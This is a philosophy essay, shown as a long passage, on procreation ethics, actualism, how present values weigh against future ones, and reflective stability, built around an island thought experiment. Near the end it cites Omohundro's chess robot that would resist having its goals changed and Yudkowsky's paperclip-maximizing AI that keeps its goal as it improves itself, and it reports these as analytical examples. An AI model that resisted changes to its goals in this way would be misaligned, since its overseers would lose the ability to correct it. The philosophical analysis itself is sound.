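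Weak actualism avoids both results. On this view, creating Misery is always wrong, because Misery would exist and be worse off. When every option creates someone miserable, the theory at least doesn't keep favouring the one we have rejected. But Gustafsson notes that it conflicts with plausible principles about how obligations relate to one another. For example, if we have to create one of two happy people, each option is better for the person it would create. If that makes each option obligatory, we have two obligations and can't fulfil both.

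### Permissions that can be used

Spencer's solution depends on a distinction between two kinds of permission. An option is *attractively permissible* if it is permissible when you choose it but not when you choose some other option. It is *elusively permissible* if it is wrong when you choose it but permissible when you choose some other option. He accepts attractive permissions and rejects elusive ones, because nobody could use an elusive permission. He argues that whatever makes an act permissible must still hold if you perform it.

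Spencer finds the same pattern in belief. A modest and honest woman might have good evidence that she would make a good politician. But being convinced of this about oneself might be a strong sign that it's false. Her evidence supports the belief only as long as she doesn't hold it, so he thinks she isn't permitted to adopt it.

Adoption may be an example of attractive permission. Suppose you can adopt one of two children, and the second would benefit slightly more. If parents may give their own child a smaller benefit instead of giving a stranger's child a larger one, then adopting the first child is permissible if you do it, because she will then be yours. If you adopt the second child instead, this justification for adopting the first doesn't apply, because she isn't yours.

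On Spencer's *stable actualism*, an option is permissible if it is best for the people who actually exist and would still be best for those who existed if we chose it. If no option passes both tests, a further rule has to take over. The three theories give these results:

| | Strong actualism | Weak actualism | Stable actualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating Joy | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
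| Not creating Joy | Permissible only if we don't create her | Permissible | Permissible only if we don't create her |
| Creating Misery | Permissible only if we don't | Wrong | Wrong |
| Not creating Misery | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

Spencer suggests two ways to handle cases in which every option creates someone miserable. We could say that all the options are wrong, or we could choose the option with the least *regret*. An option's regret is the gap between it and the best alternative, judged by the interests of the people who would exist if we chose it. If one possible person's life would be worth −10 and another's −30, and not existing counts as 0, the regrets are 10 and 30, so on the second approach we should create the first person.

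He also applies the idea to changing preferences. A woman can move to Town or to Glad City. In Glad City she would come to prefer cities, but in Town she would be indifferent between the two. If only her actual preferences matter, moving to Glad City is permissible whether or not she does it, but moving to Town is permissible only if she does it. The islanders' table is more symmetrical. If only their actual attitudes matter, switching is obligatory if they switch, and staying is obligatory if they stay.

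Counting everyone's interests breaks the symmetry, because the present islanders exist however they vote. If they stay, only they and their descendants will count, and staying will presumably be best for them. If they switch, both the people born in the houses and the parents who gave up their children will count. Stable actualism would permit the switch only if what the people born in the houses gained from existing outweighed what those parents lost.

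Spencer's theory, stable actualism, also has a consequence that many people will reject. Suppose we can create either Joy or Lesserjoy, who would be happy, but less happy than Joy. Stable actualism implies that we ought to create whichever of them we do create, so creating Lesserjoy would not be wrong. Yet most people think that Setiya's patient should wait two months and have a child without the disability. Spencer accepts this consequence as one drawback of the view that nothing can be better or worse unless it is better or worse for actual people.

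Spencer defends the result by appealing to gladness. If we had created Lesserjoy, it would be fitting to be glad that we had, and he finds it odd that we could fittingly be glad of a choice we knew beforehand to be wrong. The case of the teenage mother suggests that this is not odd, and anyone persuaded by it will give his argument little weight.

His other defence is harder to dismiss. Suppose we decide separately whether to create Joy and whether to create Lesserjoy. We may decline to create Joy, and we may create Lesserjoy. It is then puzzling that we may not do both when we make the two decisions together. But anyone who feels sure that Setiya's patient should wait could take this puzzle as a reason to doubt that creating happy people is always optional.

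### Gustafsson's two-step choices

Gustafsson shows that actualism can go wrong when one choice follows another. In the example, Alice will exist whatever you do. You can stop at the first choice or go on to a second choice between two outcomes. The numbers measure how well off people would be, and Bob never exists in outcomes where he isn't listed.

| | Stop at the first choice | Go on, then choose the first outcome | Go on, then choose the second outcome |
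|---|---|---|---|
| Case One | Alice 3 | Alice 2, Bob 5 | Alice 4, Bob 1 |
| Case Two | Alice 2 | Alice 1, Bob 7 | Alice 3 |

Suppose that you will in fact stop, and that if you went on, you would choose the first outcome. You know this, and you can't control your second choice when making the first. In Case Two, an actualist who adds up well-being reasons as follows:

1. If you went on, you would choose the outcome with Bob in it, so Bob's interests would count. The total would be 8 with Bob and 3 without him, so choosing that outcome would be right.
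2. At the first choice, you can therefore expect Alice to get 1 if you go on.
3. Since you will actually stop, only Alice's interests count now. She gets 2 if you stop, so you should stop.

Following this advice leaves Alice alone with 2, although you could have left her alone with 3. She exists in both outcomes and would have been better off if you had made the opposite choice each time.

Case One requires fewer assumptions about how to combine people's interests. Alice is the only person whose interests count, and going on and choosing the second outcome would give her 4 instead of 3, yet the same reasoning tells you to stop. An actualist could reply that Bob would count too if you went on. Gustafsson answers that you won't go on, so by the actualist's own theory Bob doesn't count.

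One reply is that you should plan both choices together rather than treat the second as fixed. Gustafsson shows that this solves Case Two but not Case One, and he constructs a longer case in which planning ahead still leads to an outcome worse for everyone. Spencer's stability condition doesn't help in Case Two, because stopping is best for Alice, the only person who exists if you stop, and the outcome with Bob has the higher total for the two people who exist if you choose it.

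These results matter because founding a society takes many decisions. The islanders would first decide whether to build the houses, and later generations would decide how to run them. If each generation counted only the people who would actually exist given its choice, their choices could together lead to a situation that everyone on the island would have had reason to avoid.

### Following the preferences

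An actualist can also defend the procreation asymmetry by following people's preferences from one outcome to another. We start in one outcome and ask which outcome the people in it prefer. If they prefer another, we move to it and ask again. Any outcome where we stop is acceptable. If we start with a person in constant pain who would prefer not to exist, we move to the outcome in which she doesn't exist and stop there, because nobody in it has a preference that would move us back. If we start with a happy person, we stay in that outcome, and if we start without her, we stay there too. So creating the happy person is optional, and creating the suffering person is wrong.

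The island case has two endpoints, because we stay wherever we start, whether among families or in the common houses. In the marriage case the path goes in a circle, so we need a further rule, such as choosing the option the man would regret least.

This helps show what people would object to, but it doesn't show that the islanders are permitted to switch. People deliberate from their actual situation, and if the islanders follow their own preferences from there, they never reach the houses. Only someone who imagines having started with the houses would end up with them, and the islanders need a reason to give that imagined starting point the same weight as their own.

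### Approval that removes an objection

In *Pessimism and Procreation*, Pallies gives future approval a more limited role. He argues that even if life turned out to be bad for us, with more pain than pleasure or more frustrated desires than satisfied ones, having children would still often be permissible, because parents can often foresee that their children will approve of having been born.

Pallies's main example is a meteor shower. You would like your father to watch it with you, but he is ill and asleep, and waking him will make him feel worse. He will also miss a sunrise that would have been just as good, so he will be worse off overall. But you know him well and have good reason to believe he will be glad you woke him. Pallies thinks it is permissible to wake him. Your father's illness is a reason to let him sleep, but his foreseeable approval weakens that reason.

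Pallies stresses that your father's approval need not be a reason *for* waking him, whereas he takes Harman to treat gladness as a reason. Suppose your father would be equally glad if you let him sleep. If his gladness gives you reasons, the two reasons cancel out, and his health becomes the deciding reason to let him sleep. If his gladness only weakens the objection to waking him, the gladness he would feel after sleeping doesn't count against waking him, so you may act on your wish for company.

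The same distinction matters on the island, where people would be glad either way. Anyone who offers later endorsement as a reason for switching has to weigh it against the endorsement that people would give to family life. That comparison isn't needed when later endorsement is a reply to a complaint about the switch. Someone raised in the houses who says "You made my life worse" has a weaker complaint if she is also glad of the life she has.

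On Pallies's view, approval excuses a harm only if you have good grounds for expecting it and it is serious enough relative to the harm. A passing whim would not justify giving your father a week of migraines. Nor does approval justify a harm if it depends on ignorance or is inappropriate, as it would be if your father loathed himself and welcomed his suffering.

Pallies argues that many parents can meet these conditions. He cites surveys of 1.3 million people in 51 countries, in which most people said they were at least moderately satisfied with their lives. He admits there is little direct evidence about whether people are glad to have been born. Being satisfied with life and preferring to have existed are different attitudes, but it would be surprising if people often had one without the other.

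Pallies argues that it can be appropriate to approve of a worse life. He imagines that a hospital nearly swapped you with another baby. The other life would have brought you better friends, more fulfilling hobbies and greater achievements, and nobody else would have been worse off. Most people would still not wish they had been swapped, because they care about their actual friends and family. Pallies concedes that this is a bias, but he doesn't think it is a mistake, because approval, unlike belief, doesn't aim at truth. He adds that souls choosing between the two lives before birth would have no such attachments and so no grounds for choosing the worse one.

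The meteor shower differs from procreation because your father already has the tastes and affections that will make him glad, and you are relying on your knowledge of them. A child who doesn't exist yet has no character for you to know, and the nurses would partly shape the characters of the islanders' children. The clown's father also foresaw his son's serious and lasting approval, and most of us still think he had no right to break his son's legs. Pallies could say that the harm was too great or that the son's approval was a way of coping. But the case suggests that approval is a weaker excuse when the person who wants it also shapes the character it comes from.

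### Being allowed to create and having a reason to

Even if Pallies is right, he has shown only that it is permissible to create someone who will approve. The procreation asymmetry suggests that we need not create people just because they would be happy, and if so, it is hard to see why their approval would require us to create them. Pallies adds that pessimism would easily explain part of the asymmetry, because if no life is good for the person living it, we can't have a duty to create people with good lives.

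A strict version of the asymmetry would make it hard to defend any society. Suppose again that ninety people in the common houses would love their lives and ten would be miserable. If the misery of the ten counts against building the houses and the happiness of the ninety does not count in favor, the islanders should not build them. But family life will also produce some miserable people, so by the same reasoning the islanders should stop having children. A more moderate version lets the happiness of the ninety offset the misery of the ten without giving anyone a reason to create the hundred.

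On that version, the reason to build has to come from elsewhere. In the meteor shower case, the reason is your wish for company. An islander who had a cruel father may already want children to grow up with many adults to turn to. If she can foresee that those children would approve, that could help her answer the charge that she would be wronging them. Her neighbour finds the houses repellent and sees no other need for them. He would learn from the children's foreseeable approval only that one objection to building the houses is weaker than he thought.

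## Weighing present values against later ones

An islander who votes only by her present values treats her successors' approval as other people's opinion. If she defers completely to their approval, she lets people who don't exist yet overrule everyone who does. She could count both sets of values, but then she needs a reason for how much weight to give each.

### Reasons a person will have later

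Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that the reasons a person will have later bear on what she should do now. If she will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks, she has a reason to start learning it today, even if she doesn't want to. If she accepted that she would need Italian but saw no reason to prepare, she would be treating her later self as less real than her present one. Nagel made a parallel argument about other people, who are as real as we are. The island example requires both arguments, since few of the people who would prize the common houses would be the islanders' later selves.

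The traveller doesn't object now to what she will want in Rome. Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* that Nagel's view is much less plausible for ideals a person will hold later but rejects now. Suppose a young pacifist expects to become an enthusiast for war. If she gave her future ideal as much weight as her present one, she would have to spend half her time working against her own cause. Holding an ideal involves thinking it better justified than its rivals, so she can't give the two equal weight while she believes in only one. Pain is different, because nobody thinks today's toothache is better justified than next year's.

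Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, retells another of Parfit's cases. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel it, and she promises not to, even if he later asks her to. He grows conservative and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because the older man can't release her from a promise she made to someone so different. This seems right, though perhaps partly because the young man had the better cause. If a young landlord had made his wife promise to evict the peasants and had later repented, few people would want her to keep her word.

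A defender of Nagel could say that a person's deepest values don't really change. In Pettigrew's example, someone prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. If a friend asks her on Monday what to deliver on Friday, she should say chocolate, because she wants to enjoy her food all week and only what she enjoys changes. For the islanders, the constant value would have to be something like living in a way they approve of, whatever that way is. Pettigrew objects that this makes it too easy to abandon one's values, since an islander who ultimately wanted only to approve of her life would be one of Rawls's bare persons.

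### Guarding against present misjudgement

Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, argues that future reasons only sometimes have authority now. Shemmer starts from the view that a person's reasons come from what she cares about, and asks whether they also come from what she will care about later.

The philosopher David Sobel thinks that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about, because your present and future selves are the same person. Shemmer replies that a birthday ten years from now will also be yours, but that gives you no reason to celebrate it today. Shemmer also imagines losing all intellectual interests one day and living only to accumulate wealth. Shemmer sees nothing wrong with such a life but isn't drawn to it, and doubts that anyone in this position must start working now for the later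 fortune.

Other philosophers count only present desires. Shemmer thinks they can't fully explain why neglecting one's future health often seems a failing, even when the wish to neglect it is stronger than any present wish to protect it.

Shemmer himself proposes that only present concerns ultimately give us reasons, but that we often misjudge what those concerns are. Temptation, fear and social pressure can make something seem to matter more to us than it does. Suppose Ilya, who is twenty, is planning a road trip with friends and expects them to urge him to drive too fast. He decides beforehand to give great weight to the reasons he will have later, such as reasons to avoid pain, and to keep to this policy when his friends tease him. Extra time to think on the road wouldn't help, because his idea of what he cares about would be distorted.

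Shemmer compares such a policy to a constitution. If changing a rule takes two-thirds of the votes instead of half, each vote for change has three-quarters of its usual force. Similarly, Ilya gives less weight than usual to the wishes that conflict with his policy, though they can still prevail if strong enough.

On the island, this reasoning would help someone who cares deeply about her grandchildren's happiness but forgets it whenever she pictures the common houses. She could sensibly decide to give her grandchildren's likely approval more weight than she feels inclined to. But the reasoning wouldn't help an islander who has thought calmly for years and still believes that parents owe their own children a special devotion. People who favour the houses also can't just assume that her belief is a distortion. Ilya, by contrast, knew before he set off how social pressure affects judgement,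 and he had read that young drivers have more accidents with friends in the car.

### A committee of selves

Pettigrew came to the problem while trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He preferred to remain child-free but thought that becoming a parent might reverse this preference. He proposes thinking of a person as a group of successive selves who may have different values, with the present self deciding for them all. In *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) compares the present self to the head of a university department. The members take turns as head, and whoever holds the post may favour her own projects a little but must also consider her colleagues'.

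The present self should rely on its own beliefs. All the selves want true beliefs, so none can complain if the present self uses its best judgement of the facts. But the other selves could complain if it considered only its own values, so Pettigrew takes a weighted average of how much the different selves value each outcome.

In his main example, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She now rates the conservation job at 5 and the police job at 3. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and rate the police job at 10. If she takes the conservation job, her values won't change. Suppose her past values get no weight, her present values get weight *a*, and her later values get the rest, 1 − *a*. The conservation job then scores 5 and the police job scores 3*a* + 10(1 − *a*), so she should join the police if *a* is less than 5/7.

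### Two rules for the island

In the first version of the islanders' table, present values give families 6 and the common houses −4, while later values give them 1 and 9. There are two ways to apply the weights:

| Rule | Score of present world | Score of new world | New world wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets of values judge both worlds | 6*a* + 1(1 − *a*) = 1 + 5*a* | −4*a* + 9(1 − *a*) = 9 − 13*a* | *a* is below 4/9 |
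| Later values count only if people come to hold them | 6 | 9 − 13*a* | *a* is below 3/13 |

Under the first rule, the islanders should switch if their present values get less than about 44 per cent of the weight. The present islanders prefer their own world by 10 points, and their successors would prefer theirs by 8. The rule weighs these preferences against each other, so later endorsement counts directly. The arithmetic is the same as when the islanders weighted each row by the chance of ending up with those values, but here the weights measure importance, so an opinion poll can't change them.

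Under the second rule, present values must get less than about 23 per cent of the weight. If the islanders keep their families, nobody will hold the later values, so the calculation leaves out the later rating of family life. If present values get no weight, this rule gives the same result as the diagonal comparison.

In the second version of the table, where people would rate the houses at only 3, the first rule still supports switching if *a* is below 1/6. The second rule never does, because the new world can score at most 3 against 6.

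Pettigrew's theory supports the second rule. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) calculates the value of adopting a child by counting only the future selves who would exist if he adopted. The book gives an example to show why. One menu offers lemon sorbet for dessert and comes with a pill that makes you love sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The other offers chocolate ice cream and comes with a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less. You would prefer chocolate with either menu, but you should obviously choose the first, because you would love the dessert you got.

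The second rule is harder on the common houses because it counts the present islanders' values in both worlds and their successors' values in only one. This seems fair while the present islanders are alive to hold their values, whichever way they vote. It becomes less clear as the generations pass, and the answer comes to depend on how far ahead the islanders decide to look. Suppose each generation gets equal weight, and only the first to live with the change rates the houses at −4. If the islanders count three later generations, the new world averages 5.75, so they should stay. If they count four, it averages 6.4, so they should switch.

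Both thresholds also assume that the two groups' ratings share a unit. If we doubled the later ratings, the threshold under the second rule would rise from 3/13 to 6/11.

### What sets the weights

Pettigrew thinks that rationality puts very few limits on how we weigh our present values against later ones. In his short summary of the book, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he describes something like a moral duty to give our future selves some weight, because the decision affects them, but he leaves open how much.

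Giving past, present and future values equal weight makes it too attractive to change oneself instead of the world. Suppose a woman in an oppressive society rates it at 2. She could improve it to a 4 through activism, or she could learn to love it as it is. If her past, present and future selves count equally, learning to love it is the better option whenever her future rating would be above 8. Pettigrew calls this the *Stoic objection*, after the advice to fit one's wishes to the world, and finds the result intolerable when she would be learning to love oppression. Even in milder cases, he thinks we would suspect that someone who changed so readily had never been very committed to her values.

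As a remedy, Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves with closer ties to the present one, such as shared memories and beliefs or similar values. For example, Fernando can commit a tenth of his future pension to charity, but he knows he will want to use the money differently when he retires. A later self that would object more strongly has values further from his present ones, so he gives it less weight. Pettigrew counts this as an advantage, since he thinks Fernando shouldn't abandon his plan just because his later self will be more extreme.

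On the island, this advice gives present values more weight, but it has an odd effect. If people would come to rate the houses at 20 instead of 9, the islanders should give those later ratings less weight, because they reflect values further from the islanders' own. This makes sense if the later enthusiasm is a kind of corruption, but less sense if people would love the houses because they were wonderful to live in.

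Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory gives little guidance because it leaves the weights so open. In Burri's reversal of Fernando's case, Fernanda now wants to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits, but knows she will later prefer to give the money to charity. Closeness of values favours the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her later values more weight because they are morally better, and notes that Pettigrew's theory can easily accommodate this. But if the theory can accommodate either choice, she can't use it to decide between them. The islanders couldn't use Burri's suggestion without first agreeing on whose values are morally better.

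Past values may count too. Pettigrew describes Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to educate her and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to take this hope into account. He argues that a person may likewise give weight to what she used to want if she now benefits from sacrifices her past selves made. The islanders' ancestors may have cleared the fields so that their descendants could farm them as families. If so, their wishes count against the houses. But after a few generations, people in the houses would owe a similar debt to those who built them.

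The answer can also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. In another of Pettigrew's examples, he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, and he rates not adopting at 1. Adopting scores 2 if the outcome is simply "becoming Sophie's parent", but 0 if he distinguishes a quiet Sophie from an outgoing one, although the facts are the same. The scores differ because his later selves' hopes and fears about Sophie will depend on what they have learned about her, while the calculation uses only his present beliefs. He replies that the description should include everything any of his selves will ever care about. The islanders would find this hard to do for people raised in a way they have never seen.

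Counting earlier values at least limits what someone can achieve by manufacturing approval. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt a child he was determined not to have. He comes to love the child and remains glad he adopted, even after learning how the government influenced him. In later work, Pettigrew uses the weighted account to look for a better test of such interventions than the person's later approval. The man's earlier opposition would then count against the government, but a strong enough love for the child could still outweigh it. If the government's methods are wrong however much he loves the child, something besides the weights has to explain why.

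### Keeping what already exists

It isn't obvious why a head of department may favour her own projects a little. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a better reason for favouring the present in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He argued that we have a reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when we could replace it with something better. Someone who wanted only to maximise value would melt down a fine statue to make a slightly finer one. Cohen thought this person doesn't really value the statue, because she treats it as a mere container for value that another statue could hold just as well.

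One of his examples was All Souls, his Oxford college. Another was an eraser that he had kept since the start of his career and wouldn't have exchanged for a new one. He valued the college for what it was, and the eraser because of his history with it. The islanders could value family life in both ways.

Cohen did not extend this protection to injustice, so his view doesn't defend slavery. It also allows a large enough improvement to justify a loss. His view fits the island well because even people in the common houses would rate family life at 1, so both sides could agree that it has some value. Suppose we represent Cohen's reason by adding points to whichever valuable way of life already exists. Under the second rule, 3 extra points for families would be enough to stop the new world from winning, however little weight we gave present values.

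These points support giving weight to people's existing way of life, not to their present values. People who had grown bored with a valuable tradition would still have a reason to keep it. Because the families exist before anyone votes, the argument also avoids the circularity of relying on approval that only the switch would produce.

However, the same reason would protect the common houses once they existed. Suppose the islanders switched and people came to rate their life there at 3, as in the second version of the table. If they restored family life, the generation that grew up with it would rate it at 6. But if existing ways of life get more than 3 extra points, the islanders should keep the houses. Cohen's argument therefore gives each generation a reason to keep what it has inherited, as long as that has value, but it doesn't show that families are better than common houses.

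### Testing for status quo bias

Attachment to what exists can also be a mistake. In a 1989 experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to let them swap. About nine in ten of each group kept what they had. It is unlikely that nearly everyone happened to get the item they already preferred, so having it probably affected their choice.

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks that increasing a quantity would make things worse, we ask whether reducing it would too. If she says yes, she should explain why the present amount happens to be the best. If she can't, we have reason to suspect that she favours it only because it is the present amount.

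Suppose the island's children already spend their mornings with a village nurse. An islander who thinks that either more or less time with the nurse would be bad for them should explain why. She might say that the children need other adults' company but also need their evenings at home. Bostrom and Ord accept explanations of this kind, and they also allow that the burdens and risks of a change can be good reasons to avoid it.

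They add a second test, using intelligence as the example. Suppose a chemical in the water is about to make everyone less intelligent, and we prevent this with a therapy that raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, leaving people more intelligent than they were at the start. If we wouldn't want to undo the therapy, it is hard to argue that raising intelligence would have been bad originally, unless we objected to the burdens or risks of making the change.

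The islanders could try a simpler exercise. They imagine that a storm destroys their cottages and forces them all into common houses for a year, after which they have enough timber to rebuild. An islander who would rebuild immediately isn't opposing the houses out of attachment to the status quo. If an islander would rather stay, and not just to avoid the work of rebuilding, much of her original opposition was probably reluctance to change. But each islander has to answer using her present values. If she imagines living in the houses until she comes to love them, her wish to stay would again be later endorsement, and would not show that her original opposition was a bias.

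Cohen could admit that he would favour whichever valuable arrangement already existed and deny that this was a bias. The reversal test is aimed at people who say that a change would make things worse, whereas he thought we can have reason to keep something even when a change would make things better. So an islander who opposes the houses because she thinks family life is better should be willing to take the test, and she may well pass. If she opposes them because family life is what the island already has, she has to accept that her great-grandchildren could one day defend the houses for the same reason.

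## Values that would choose to keep themselves

Suppose a trader offers the islanders a drink that would leave their cottages standing but give them the values of people raised in the common houses. If an islander would refuse after thinking it over, her values are *reflectively stable*, meaning that she would choose to keep them on reflection.

Reflective stability differs from later endorsement. The islander with the drink in her hand judges a possible change by the values she already has, while people in the common houses judge a past change by the values it gave them. Either can occur without the other. A nurse might be glad that the islanders built the houses but wish she cared less about her colleagues' praise, so she would welcome a drink that stopped her caring about it. Another nurse might never give up her strict standards and conclude, by those standards, that the houses were a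 mistake.

### Why most people would refuse

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Yudkowsky had earlier used a similar pill to ask whether killing would still be right, but here he asks whether Gandhi would take it. Gandhi refuses because he foresees that he would kill people, and he judges those deaths by his current values. He may also foresee that he would be pleased with the pill afterwards, but he sees that as just another fact about the murderer he would become.

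Gandhi wants people to live, and they are safer if he goes on wanting it. He can reason this way without being proud of his values or thinking them correct. Almost any goal gives its holder a similar reason to keep it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. If someone tried to make it value checkers too, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. So a set of values can be stable merely because its holder can predict the effects of losing it, and that stability isn't evidence that the values are good.

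There are exceptions, in which a system changes its goals because the change serves the goals it already has. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and that a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) lists three more. A system might have a goal that refers to its own stored goals, such as keeping a certain number in its memory at zero. It might delete part of a long list of goals to save space. Or it might come to value revenge, even when taking it would harm the system, and show this to its rivals so that they never attack.

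### Values that call for their own replacement

Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, builds a general theory from cases like the last one. He argues that it is rational to keep a set of preferences only if no other set would better satisfy the first. Suppose you want as many of my marbles as you can get, and I am tired of guarding them. I offer you five if you come to want exactly five. If you refuse, you get none. Wanting as many marbles as possible therefore gives you a reason to want exactly five instead.

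By this reasoning, Gandhi might take the pill after all. Suppose an invader will massacre a city unless he believes that Gandhi would retaliate, and Gandhi can convince him only by really wanting to retaliate. If the threat were sure to work, nobody would die, and Gandhi's love of peace would give him a reason to become someone who wanted revenge.

In Macintosh's second marble case, I will give you five marbles only if you come to hate marbles, and then I will force them on you. He thinks it is still rational to change, because the change gets you more of what you want now, even though the result will make you miserable.

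Someone could object that a prudent person also considers what she will want later. Macintosh replies that she can't choose by both sets of preferences when they conflict. If she now prefers films to a house and will later prefer a house to films, she would have to rank each above the other. But this shows only that she can't fully adopt both rankings at once. She can still give each some weight, as Pettigrew does. If she gives enough weight to her later hatred of marbles, she should turn down the second offer.

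Another objection, which would hold on the satisfaction view, is that nobody can satisfy a preference by losing it, because they must still have the preference when its object arrives. Macintosh answers with the example of life insurance. A father who buys it wants his family to be secure after his death, when he will no longer want anything, and his purchase is rational. So people can aim at what they want without aiming to keep wanting it.

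Macintosh also has to explain why someone who changes her deepest preferences is still the same person. He imagines Christ deterring an evil empire by acquiring the vengeful preferences of Dr. Strangelove, the mad strategist in Stanley Kubrick's film. If the empire had rewired Christ's brain by force, we might say he no longer existed. But Macintosh thinks Christ survives when he changes because his love of people requires it, much as someone survives changing her beliefs in response to new evidence.

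Macintosh's argument would apply on the island if the present islanders needed the later values to get something they already want. Suppose an epidemic is coming and the region's one doctor will treat only people who sincerely love common houses. Islanders who care more about their children's lives than about raising them would have a reason to take the trader's drink. Their reason would be to get the medicine, and their gladness afterwards would not strengthen it.

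### When both sides would refuse

No doctor makes such a demand in the original case. The islanders refuse the drink because they expect people with the later values to stop giving their own children the devotion they owe them. If the trader offers people in the common houses a drink that would restore the old values, they refuse too, because they expect people with those values to shut children up in families again. Each group correctly predicts how it would act with the other's values.

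Yudkowsky calls a feature like this a *reflectively consistent degree of freedom*: it has several possible versions that are incompatible, and whoever has one version would choose to keep it. His examples are Gandhi's values and those of a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If such an AI couldn't understand general relativity or kept losing at poker, we could expect it to correct these faults as it improved itself, because they would hinder it in making paperclips. Wanting paperclips would not hinder it, so becoming more intelligent would not change that goal.

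Stability therefore can't settle the islanders' dispute when both sides have it, and it would be a poor guide even if only one side did. Suppose the islanders were slightly unsure about family life and would let a good argument change their minds, while children in the common houses learned that doubt is a disease. The children's values would be more stable because the children had stopped thinking about them. The slaveholder who refuses his pill has more stable values than one who suspects he is doing wrong, but nobody would prefer his values for that reason.

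Instability can still matter to the person who discovers it. If an islander realises that she would be relieved to lose her possessiveness about her children, she has a reason to try to lose it. That reason comes from what she already values and doesn't depend on whether people in the common houses are satisfied with their values.

### A path of small steps

Perhaps the islanders could move gradually from one stable set of values to the other, approving of each step as they took it. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) shows what can go wrong. Gandhi would refuse the murder pill even for $1 million. But suppose he is offered the same sum to take a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would still be extremely peaceful and could save lives by giving the money to charity.

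Then he hears the same offer again. The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and stop at 95 per cent of his old reluctance. But the 95 per cent Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about peace and doesn't mind dropping to 90. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming five points less reluctant, he can take all 100 pills in twenty rounds of five, ending with $100 million and no reluctance to kill anyone.

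Each Gandhi approves of the next few steps, but the first Gandhi rejects the last one. Approval doesn't carry over from step to step because Gandhi's preferences keep changing. Macintosh's account of identity doesn't rule out this outcome. Every change serves the preferences Gandhi had just before it, so the murderer would still count as Gandhi.

Alexander proposes that Gandhi set a limit before he starts. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, and the 95 per cent Gandhi will wish he could move it to 90. But without a limit, a Gandhi who foresees the whole sequence should refuse even the first pill, giving up a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly anyone would notice.

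Something similar could happen on the island without pills. One generation has all the children eat together at noon. The next, which grew up with this, lets the children sleep in a common house during the summer, and the one after that lets them sleep there all year. Eventually people stop recording whose child is whose. Alexander thinks real slippery slopes work this way when changing a rule also changes people's opinions about which rules to change next.

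The path might also run the other way. People in the common houses could let a nurse take a favourite child home for the summer, then for the winter, and a few generations later they could all be living in families. If people would approve of every step in both directions, their approval doesn't support one end over the other. A murderer would presumably also accept a million dollars to become 1 per cent more peaceful, so whoever pays the men to take the pills could lead either one to the other's values.

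Still, people should sometimes go where their first values forbid. A society might free its slaves in stages, beginning with a ban on selling children away from their mothers, even though the slaveholders who voted for that ban would have been horrified by full emancipation. The important difference may be that Gandhi learns nothing from his pills, whereas each stage of emancipation could show people something they had refused to see. But this again raises the question of which changes in values count as learning.

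### What would make a change acceptable

One possible test is whether people favour a change both by the values they start with and by those they end up with. The first marble case passes, because you want the deal beforehand and are content with your five marbles afterwards. The second marble case and Gandhi's slide into murder both fail. The islanders' switch also fails, because they reject it by their present values.

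This test prevents a good deal of harm, but it also rules out any change that the starting values oppose. A slaveholder who hates the idea of emancipation could block it, even if he would be glad of it later. The test also allows some changes that it should stop. If the slaveholder has a few doubts about slavery and wishes he didn't, he could take a pill to remove them and be pleased both before and after.

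Also requiring approval at every step would catch changes that take someone through a stage she would hate. But it wouldn't improve the values that people judge by, so the slaveholder could still lose his doubts one at a time and approve of each loss.

A more ambitious test is what an *idealized* version of a person would approve of, for example if she knew all the facts and had thought them through. Lewis's appeal to full and vivid imagination is one form of this test. The slaveholder might fail it even though he is satisfied with himself, because he has never properly imagined a slave's life.

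The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds this approach attractive but doubts that it can supply an authoritative standard. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, and an altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her idealized self has read the novel, perhaps she should become an egoist, but if it hasn't, we have kept a book from someone who was supposed to know everything. It doesn't help to ask whether the novel could have won readers over to a bad cause equally well, because its effect may depend on exactly what it says.

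Carlsmith also points out how strange a fully informed person would be. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. This being can't explain to the ordinary Carlsmith why that is better than a field of happy puppies. The ordinary Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process, but that doesn't tell him whether the process would show him something precious or turn him into an alien.

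Asking the person herself may not identify the right process, because she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about what to value. If we accept her present view of how to reflect, she can never be wrong about it, and we can't ask what her idealized self would say without already knowing how to idealize her. Many processes would also produce a person who approves of them. For example, someone could brainwash Carlsmith into caring only about paperclips and into regarding the brainwashing as enlightenment. So methods of reflection, like values, can lead people to approve of them, and rival methods can all have the approval of the people they produce.

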